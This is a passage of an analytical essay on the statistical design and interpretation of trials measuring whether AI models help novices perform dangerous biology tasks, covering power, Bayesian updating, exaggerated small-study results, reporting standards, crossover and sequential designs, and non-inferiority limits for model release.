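Righetti also saw some reassurance in the result, writing in the METR post that it suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But he cautioned that the trial directly tested only one kind of threat and might underestimate what people could do with the same models outside a study. He also observed that policymakers want clean "yes/no" answers, while science is often messy and full of caveats. That demand may help explain why the caveats disappear.

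By November 2026, some readers were treating the absence of uplift as a fact to explain. Rodriguez and colleagues asked in their title why language models "didn't" uplift novices, and wrote that the models had "failed" to do so. They describe a debate between people who thought the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge and people who thought the models were not good enough yet. Both explanations assume that AI did not help, but it may have helped a little in a trial too small to show it. Rodriguez and colleagues also found evidence of bad advice, which is still useful because it comes from participants' records rather than from the comparison between the trial's arms.

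Hong and colleagues argue that there is a gap between what models achieve on a computer and how much they help in a laboratory. This popular interpretation is better supported than the claim that AI had no effect. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, reads their trial together with another preprint from the same month and finds "a nuanced and useful story". In a trial of computer-based biology problems, also published that February, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. That ratio is 2.9 times (approximate 95 per cent interval 1.3 to 6.5) the pooled estimate of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task. Accuracy on questions and success at laboratory tasks are different measures, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two ratios.

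### How far the result should move a reader

Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a result should change their beliefs. They assign each hypothesis a probability before seeing the data, multiply it by the chance of getting those data if the hypothesis is true, and rescale the products to add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose AI either makes no difference to novices' chance of completing the core tasks, makes success 1.42 times as likely, or makes it three times as likely. Each of the nine people who succeeded in the Active Site trial would have had about a 50 per cent chance of coming from the AI arm under the first hypothesis, 59 per cent under the second, and 75 per cent under the third. The table shows the chance that exactly four of the nine would come from the AI arm under each hypothesis, and how probable a reader who began by thinking all three equally likely should now consider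 each one.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the trial | Chance of four out of nine | Probability after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 33% | 24% | 53% |
| 1.42 times as likely | 33% | 18% | 39% |
| Three times as likely | 33% | 4% | 8% |

After the trial, this reader should consider a threefold gain much less likely and a modest gain slightly more likely. The data count so heavily against the threefold gain that both other hypotheses become more likely.

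If a reader considers only two possibilities, no difference and a modest gain (a ratio of 1.42), and thinks them equally likely, the data lower the probability of the modest gain from 50 to 42 per cent. A headline reporting only that the difference was not significant should lower it from 50 to just 49 per cent, because a trial of this size would produce a non-significant result about 95 per cent of the time if AI had no effect and about 90 per cent of the time if the ratio were 1.42.

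The answer also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Someone who gave 60 per cent probability to the modest gain, 30 per cent to the threefold gain and 10 per cent to no difference should now be 75 per cent confident in the modest gain. Two people can therefore read the trial correctly and still disagree about whether AI helps, but both should now doubt a threefold gain. The calculation uses only the main outcome. Including the intermediate steps, where the AI arm was usually ahead, would shift both readers somewhat towards a modest gain.

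The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk only slightly, but their forecasts of whether novices could complete a full virus-making procedure fell much more. The difference makes sense, because the trial measured laboratory skill and an outbreak depends on many other things.

Their forecasts for a repeat of the trial are harder to justify. The median forecast was that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed in 2026. The middle half of the forecasts ran only from 6 to 7.5 per cent, even though the 2025 result was compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2 and 13 per cent and the repeat would use newer models. The narrow range probably reflects how much the forecasters disagreed, not how uncertain each one was.

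### When a small study finds a significant effect

A small study can also mislead when its result is significant. In 2014, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described two errors that become common when power is low. A significant result can greatly exaggerate the true effect (an error of magnitude) or point in the wrong direction (an error of sign).

Suppose a trial has 77 people per arm, 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, and AI truly makes success 1.42 times as likely. The success rate with AI is then 9.4 per cent, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. The standard error of the measured difference is

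√(0.066 × 0.934/77 + 0.094 × 0.906/77) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. To be significant, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 times as large, or about 8.6 points. The trial has only about a 10 per cent chance of producing a difference that large.

Any significant result from this trial must therefore overstate the true difference at least threefold, because 8.6 is about three times 2.8. On average, significant results would overstate it almost fourfold, and about one in 20 of them would wrongly suggest that AI made people perform worse. If 100 teams ran the same trial, about 90 would report no significant difference, and nearly all of the other ten would report a benefit far larger than the true one.

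*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a marketing study of 919 website visits, which found that changing buttons from square to rounded increased clicks by 55 per cent (*p* = 0.037). Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites, each with about two million users or more. They measured increases of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none of them significant.

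They calculated that the original study had only a 3 per cent chance of detecting a 2 per cent increase, which they considered a realistic effect. With so little power, if the true increase were 2 per cent, a significant result in the right direction would overstate it about 28-fold on average. The original confidence interval, from about 3 to 147 per cent, indicated some of this uncertainty, but the published headline was the point estimate of 55 per cent.

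Exaggerated findings can also keep circulating after they are refuted. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment with 42 students which suggested that holding a confident pose for a minute changed people's hormones and made them feel more powerful. A larger study failed to reproduce the result in 2015, and the original paper's lead author disowned the claim the following year. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that people still play a popular talk about it more than 5,000 times a day.

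In uplift research, an exaggerated result could lead a developer to restrict a useful model more than necessary. It could also make the next study too small. If researchers took the smallest significant difference in the example above as the true effect, they would plan to detect a rise from 6.6 to 15.2 per cent, which takes about 200 people per arm. Detecting the actual rise to 9.4 per cent takes about 1,500 per arm. The second trial would therefore have only an 18 per cent chance of a significant result. If it found no significant difference, people might wrongly conclude that the first result had been pure chance or that newer safeguards had worked.

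### Reporting what a study could detect

Better reporting would prevent many of these misreadings. As well as advising developers to state what an uplift experiment has the power to detect, *STREAM (ChemBio)* provides a checklist for benchmark reports. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. Several items on the checklist would be just as useful for uplift studies. They ask whether a developer's report:

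- states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability;
- gives measures of uncertainty;
- says what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance;
- describes notable disagreements about what the results mean.

The first item would have been especially useful for Meta's chemical and biological study. If a company says beforehand that it will rule out a dangerous gain only when the whole confidence interval is below a stated limit, it cannot later treat any non-significant result as reassurance. Righetti similarly recommends in the METR post that companies decide in advance which trial results would require stronger safeguards.

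Outsiders can also use the standard to score how well developers report their tests. Its creators cite earlier reviews which found that developers' reports often omit basic details of their methods. Published uplift studies also vary in how much they report. Hong and colleagues give confidence intervals and calculate their statistical power, and RAND listed the score of every plan in its 2024 study. OpenAI did not say how many tests it had corrected for, and Anthropic did not define the margins of error in its Claude 4 results.

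Companies have good reason to withhold some details of biological tests, because those details could help an attacker. The standard suggests that they show these details to an independent third party, who can vouch for the work. But confidence intervals and minimum detectable effects reveal nothing about how to make a weapon, so security is a poor reason to leave them out.

The standard covers how clearly developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. A study of ten people could follow every recommendation and still be too small to detect a large effect, though readers would at least know about that limitation.

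Stating these figures takes little space. The main finding of the Active Site trial could read:

Of 77 novices with mid-2025 AI models, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was −1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), and the risk ratio was 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62). Given the completion rate without AI, the trial had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase only if AI raised the rate to about 22 per cent or more, which is 3.3 times the rate without it. The result makes a threefold gain unlikely but is compatible with a doubling, a modest gain, no effect or a lower completion rate with AI.

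The 22 per cent figure assumes a two-sided test. With the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, it would be about 20 per cent, or three times the control rate.

Readers can use the minimum detectable effect to judge how surprising it is that the trial found nothing. The confidence interval is the better guide to how large the gain might be because it uses the trial's results. Its upper limit of 2.62 is below the minimum detectable ratio of 3.3 partly because the AI arm happened to do slightly worse. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the upper limit would have been well above 3.

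## Designs and analyses that detect smaller effects

A study can detect smaller effects without more participants if it removes some of the noise or gets more information from each person. Every method of doing so has a price, usually an extra assumption or a less realistic task. (The worked examples are calculations, with the same power and significance level as before unless stated otherwise.)

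### Testing each person with and without AI

In a crossover design, every participant does one task with AI and a similar one without it. The analysis uses the difference between each person's two scores, so someone who is good at everything no longer adds noise. If scores have a variance of σ² in both conditions and a person's two scores have a correlation of ρ, the average difference across *n* people has a variance of

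2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With separate arms of *n* people each, the variance of the estimated effect is 2σ²/*n*. Because each person in a crossover supplies two scores, it needs half as many people even if the correlation between those scores, ρ, is 0, and fewer as ρ rises. Detecting a *d* of 0.2 takes 786 people across two separate arms, but a crossover needs only 197 if ρ is 0.5 and 118 if ρ is 0.7.

People also learn from the first task, whether or not they had AI. If half start with AI and half without it, practice raises the "with AI" scores of one half and the "without AI" scores of the other by the same amount, so the two gains cancel. If everyone gets the model second, as in the group at Amazon that revised its plans, the gain from practice is counted as part of the model's effect.

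People who start with AI keep some of its benefit when they lose access, since they may remember an explanation or reuse a plan. Changing the order does not solve this problem, which is called carry-over. If they keep a fraction *c* of the benefit, the measured effect shrinks to (1 − *c*/2) of the true one. With *c* at 40 per cent, the study measures 80 per cent of the true effect and needs about 1.6 times as many people. Drug trials can wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second, but waiting does not reliably remove what people learned from a model.

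A crossover suits short, unrelated tasks better than long training. In principle, it could cut the number of people needed to detect a 1.42-fold gain in the Active Site trial's main outcome from about 3,000 to about 760, if the correlation between a person's results in the two periods (ρ) were 0.5. But each participant would spend 16 weeks in the laboratory instead of eight, and would no longer be a novice in the second half. METR's trials also compared people with themselves, by assigning each developer's tasks to be done with or without AI, but this assignment gave developers a reason to withhold tasks.

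### Adjusting for earlier ability

Researchers can remove some of the differences between people without giving anyone both conditions. They measure ability before the trial, use it to predict each person's result, and analyse how far the actual result departs from the prediction. If the earlier measure explains a share R² of the variance in scores, the remaining variance is

σ²(1 − R²)

and the required sample shrinks by the same factor. For a single earlier test, R² is the square of its correlation with the final score. The table shows how many people in total a study needs to detect a *d* of 0.2, compared with 786 for separate arms with no adjustment. In the crossover column, the correlation is between a person's scores with and without AI.

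| Correlation | Separate arms, adjusted for an earlier test | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 716 | 275 |
| 0.5 | 590 | 197 |
| 0.7 | 402 | 118 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 40 |

Adjusting for an earlier test helps little if its scores weakly predict the outcome. A test with a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9 per cent of the variance in the outcome. Adjustment is also less useful when success is rare, because even with a good test of ability, researchers can seldom identify the few people who will succeed.

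Adjusting for ability takes little extra work, however. Participants take one more test, and researchers must choose the adjustment before they see the results so that they cannot pick the version they like best. They must also measure ability before anyone gets the model, because adjusting for something the model has already changed could remove part of its effect.

Some useful information about participants, such as a CV or a writing sample, is in a form that ordinary statistics cannot use. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) proposes having a language model read descriptions of the participants and predict who will do better. The analysis then treats these predictions as one more measure of earlier ability.

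When Lowe and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to predict each person's outcome separately, its answers were too similar to be useful. For example, it predicted that none of the defendants in a study of reoffending would be arrested again. The researchers therefore gave it pairs of people and asked which person would have the higher outcome. They asked about each pair twice, once in each order, because the model slightly favoured whoever was listed first. Each person's score was the number of times the model chose them.

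A statistical model then uses this score and the ordinary measures to predict each person's result, without using that person's own outcome. With equal chances of assignment to either arm, the estimated effect has a variance of about

(E₁ + E₀)²/N

where E₁ and E₀ are the typical prediction errors in the two arms and N is the total number of people. If the predictions are good, the errors and the variance are small. If they are useless, the statistical model can largely ignore them, so a bad language model does not bias the estimate.

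Lowe and colleagues tried this on data from three existing studies, none of them an uplift study. In a trial of whether free access to scientific papers increases citations, the language model read the titles and abstracts of 1,248 papers. Precision improved for all five journals, and for *Science* it improved as much as it would have with nearly 50 per cent more papers. In a trial of an algebra course with 19,053 students, the gain was equivalent to only 3 per cent more students, because an earlier algebra test already predicted the results well. Precision did not improve in the third study, which was about reoffending.

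The gain was largest where the other measures were poor and the text was informative. The method might help the many uplift studies that are small and collect written applications, though a good ability test would probably capture much of the same information. It cost $70 or less for each of the three studies. The main danger is that the language model's training data may include the outcomes, which would undermine the guarantee against bias. This is unlikely in a new trial if the model is given only what participants wrote before they were assigned to groups.

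### Graded and step-by-step outcomes

A study that scores how far each participant gets can detect a gain that it would miss by recording only who finishes. Suppose progress through a project follows a bell-shaped curve and only the top 6.6 per cent of people without AI finish. If AI moves everyone forward by 0.19 standard deviations, the completion rate rises to 9.4 per cent, which is 1.42 times as high. Detecting that gain from completion rates takes about 1,500 people per arm, but detecting the same shift from progress scores takes about 445.

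Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that measuring the sub-tasks of complex work preserves information. Partial credit does the same for questions with several correct options. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, described below, counted how many options a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right set. By this measure, people with AI were closer to the correct answer at every checkpoint, even when neither group had it exactly right.

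The reduction in sample size from graded scoring assumes that AI moves everyone forward by the same amount. If AI helps only with the early steps, a graded score will show a gain even though no more projects are finished. The DNA-assembly results in the Active Site trial fit that pattern. If the danger comes only from finished work, progress scores are indirect evidence of it, and researchers should report completions as well.

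### Pooling results and choosing a prior

Researchers can also combine results from several tasks, as the hierarchical Bayesian model of the Active Site trial did.

If the effects vary between tasks with a standard deviation of τ, and the study measures each with an independent standard error of *s*, the average over K tasks has a standard error of

√((τ² + s²)/K)

More participants reduce *s* but not τ. Suppose τ is 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio typically varies between tasks by a factor of about 1.35. With five tasks, the 95 per cent interval would extend about 30 per cent either side of the average ratio, even with unlimited participants. With 20 tasks, it would extend about 14 per cent. A study that aims to describe a whole field of work may therefore gain more from extra tasks than from extra people.

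Five tasks are also too few to estimate τ well, so the answer depends partly on the prior, the values researchers consider plausible before seeing the data. Hong and colleagues estimated a pooled 1.42-fold gain using weakly informative priors, which discourage only extreme values.

The main outcome of their trial shows how much a prior can matter when successes are few. The measured ratio was 0.79, and the standard error of its logarithm was 0.65. The table shows this result combined with each of two priors, both centred on no effect.

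| Prior: 95 per cent probability that the ratio is between | Estimate after the trial | 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 10 | 0.83 | 0.27 to 2.55 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.52 to 1.74 |

With the narrow prior, a doubling looks very unlikely. But less than a quarter of the information behind that conclusion came from the trial, and the rest came from the prior. A sceptic about AI risk and someone worried about it could choose different priors in good faith and report different upper limits. Researchers who use this method should show results under several priors, including one that allows for large gains.

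### Adding participants as models appear

In a sequential trial, researchers analyse the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. They need a stricter threshold for significance, because if they check five times at equal intervals and stop at the first *p*-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 14 per cent.

The widely used O'Brien-Fleming rule requires very strong evidence at the early checks and close to the usual standard at the last one. With five checks, it increases the largest possible sample by only about 3 per cent. If AI has a large effect, the trial will probably stop early, which would help a developer with a release date. If the effect is modest, the trial will usually run for most of its planned length.

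A trial can also stay open and add an arm whenever a new model appears, a design medical researchers call a platform trial. Its main advantage is that several models can share one control arm. Testing four models in separate trials that could each detect a *d* of 0.2 would require 3,144 people in total. A single trial with the same power for each model would require about 1,770, a third of them in the control arm.

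The full saving requires all four models to be in the trial at the same time. Because conditions change, a model added a year later needs new controls tested over the same period, which reduces the saving.

The organisers also have to assign new participants to the new model instead of giving it to everyone already in the trial. Active Site added GPT-5 to its AI arm on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the sessions ended. That kept the tools up to date, but the trial can't separate the effects of the old and new models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version during a study. Paskov and colleagues say this requires developers to keep old versions available to researchers.

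One practitioner suggested that phased product releases, which companies often use, could supply participants more cheaply. If capacity or location decides who gets access first, researchers can compare early users with those still waiting. This could produce very large samples for office work or programming. It is less useful for dangerous tasks, which ordinary users do not attempt, and it gives results only after some people already have the model.

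### Trials shared by several developers

If three developers each ran a trial with 50 people per arm, each could detect a *d* of 0.56. If they agreed on the same tasks, control conditions and grading, they could combine their data and detect an average effect of 0.32. Each developer could also compare its own 50 users with all 150 control participants and detect an effect of 0.46.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped to fund the Active Site trial, and staff from six companies helped with its design or operations. Giving participants models from three developers was closer to how an attacker might work, but it produced no separate estimate for any company's model. An average across models can also hide one that is much more helpful than the others, so developers that need separate estimates need a separate arm for each model.

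Shared tasks would reduce costs too. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that there would be "huge economies of scale" if organisations contributed tasks to a common library. But they warn that researchers might then settle on what is easy to measure instead of what matters. Companies could also train their models on tasks that became widely known.

### Many short tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of novices working on computer-based biology problems, combined several of these methods. It had 57 participants. The tasks it lists add up to 210, drawn from eight sets of questions and exercises, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours.

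Ten of the participants, who had backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, alternated between using AI and working without it on successive questions over two months. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Researchers assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single longer task. The listed assignments imply about 450 attempts in total, nearly 400 of them by the ten who alternated.

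The paper reports a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but labels the interval an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology exercise in which everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so the control group did not have to search for it.

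The design made the result much more precise than the main outcome of the Active Site laboratory trial. The standard error of the log odds ratio was about 0.24, compared with 0.69 in the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial would have needed about eight times as many people, or roughly 1,200, to match that precision.

Most of this gain came from many separate attempts. A participant who failed one question could still succeed at the next, whereas some laboratory tasks depended on earlier ones. Ten people worked in both conditions, so their differences in general ability also largely cancelled out.

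Whether a study could detect an effect depended as much on the size of the effect as on the design. The Active Site trial would have had a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had raised the odds of completing the laboratory tasks 4.16-fold. Using many short tasks made the estimate for the computer-based tasks more precise, but if the gain had been only 1.42-fold, a study with the same standard error would still have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

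If people differ in how much they gain from AI, the uncertainty this adds to the estimated average gain shrinks only with more people, not with more questions for the same ten. The study also set the order of conditions for the ten by alternation rather than at random, and they could have learned from one question to the next.

The study was less realistic because it involved no laboratory work, so participants did not have to handle cells, notice contamination or repeat a failed experiment. They also received well-formed questions with known answers, so they could paste a question into a model without deciding what to ask. About 80 per cent of those with AI asked it directly for an answer at least once. On most of the question sets with available data, the best model alone scored higher than novices with AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 0.49 and novices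 with AI scored 0.25.

The result is therefore strong evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, but weak evidence that it helps them do laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* calls the transfer to physical laboratories "an urgent open question". A developer could use short tasks to find the steps where a model helps most, then reserve its limited laboratory time for those steps.

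### Showing that uplift is below a limit

All these methods make a study more precise, but where only a significant result leads to safeguards, a small study still makes release more likely. Equivalence and non-inferiority tests formalise the strict precautionary rule described earlier. Researchers state in advance the largest effect they would accept, and the study has to show that the true effect is smaller.

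Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and an equivalence test to show that two drugs differ by less than a stated amount in either direction. In a safety study, only an increase in dangerous ability matters, so the one-sided non-inferiority test is usually enough. At a one-sided 5 per cent level, the model passes if the upper end of a 90 per cent confidence interval for the increase is below the largest acceptable increase.

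If AI truly has no effect and the success rate is *p* in both arms, the number of people needed in each arm is

n = (z(α) + z(β))² × 2p(1 − p)/M²

where *M* is the largest acceptable increase in the success rate. With 80 per cent power the two *z* terms are 1.64 and 0.84. At the Active Site control rate of 6.6 per cent, a 1.42-fold rise is an increase of 2.77 percentage points. The formula gives 6.18 × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934/0.0277² ≈ 992, or about 1,000 people per arm.

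This assumes the limit is a fixed number of percentage points. If it is instead a multiple of the control arm's observed success rate, chance errors in that rate matter more. The table gives approximate numbers for both kinds of limit.

| Largest acceptable gain | People per arm, limit fixed in points | People per arm, limit set as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42-fold | 992 | 1,424 |
| Twofold | 175 | 365 |
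| Threefold | 44 | 145 |
| Fivefold | 11 | 68 |

Excluding a fivefold rise takes far fewer people than excluding a 1.42-fold one. The estimate of 11 people per arm is too low, because the expected number of successes in each arm would be below one and the approximation would fail. The estimate of 68 is more realistic. The Active Site trial had about 76 people per arm, which was enough to exclude a fivefold rise.

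Showing that the gain in success rate is below 2.77 percentage points takes 1,000 people per arm if the model doesn't help at all, but about 3,900 if it truly raises the success rate 1.2-fold.

Reversing the test also changes which mistakes are dangerous. Non-use and contamination shrink the measured gain, so they make the model look safer. With the 20 per cent non-use and 5 per cent contamination from the earlier example, a true rise of 3.7 points would appear as 2.8. Such a trial therefore needs strict checks on who used the model. It could also include a third arm with help that almost certainly works, such as an expert tutor. If those participants did no better than the control group, the trial was probably incapable of detecting uplift.

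### Could the burden block releases?

One objection is that few developers could meet such a standard. On the earlier assumptions about Active Site's costs, a trial of 2,000 people would cost roughly $8 million to $25 million, and it would take much longer than the few weeks available before a release. At 80 per cent power, even a harmless model would fail one time in five. Small companies might be unable to release anything, and a large company could afford to repeat the trial until its model passed.

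Supporters of such tests can reply that the limit can vary by task, depending on how much harm an extra success might cause. If an outbreak kills 100,000 people, the rough straight line drawn earlier through the forecasters' answers implies about 20 more expected deaths a year for each percentage point of extra success among novices. A limit of 200 expected deaths a year would allow a rise of 10 points, which a trial could rule out with 77 people per arm. A limit of 20 would allow a rise of only one point and require about 7,600 people per arm. The forecasts are far too uncertain to set a real limit, but the example shows how strongly the required sample size depends on it.

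This reply works well for moderate risks but less well for catastrophic ones, which call for the strictest limits and so the largest trials. For catastrophic risks, failing the test would have to lead to something less drastic than a ban. A developer could release the model with stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, or give access only to vetted users while it collects more data.

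Someone also has to choose the limit before the trial, and a developer that chooses its own has a reason to set it high. With a fivefold limit, a trial smaller than Active Site's would usually pass a model that has no effect and would sometimes pass one that doubles the success rate. A government institute or another independent body would be better placed to set the limit, and could publish its reasons along with the number.
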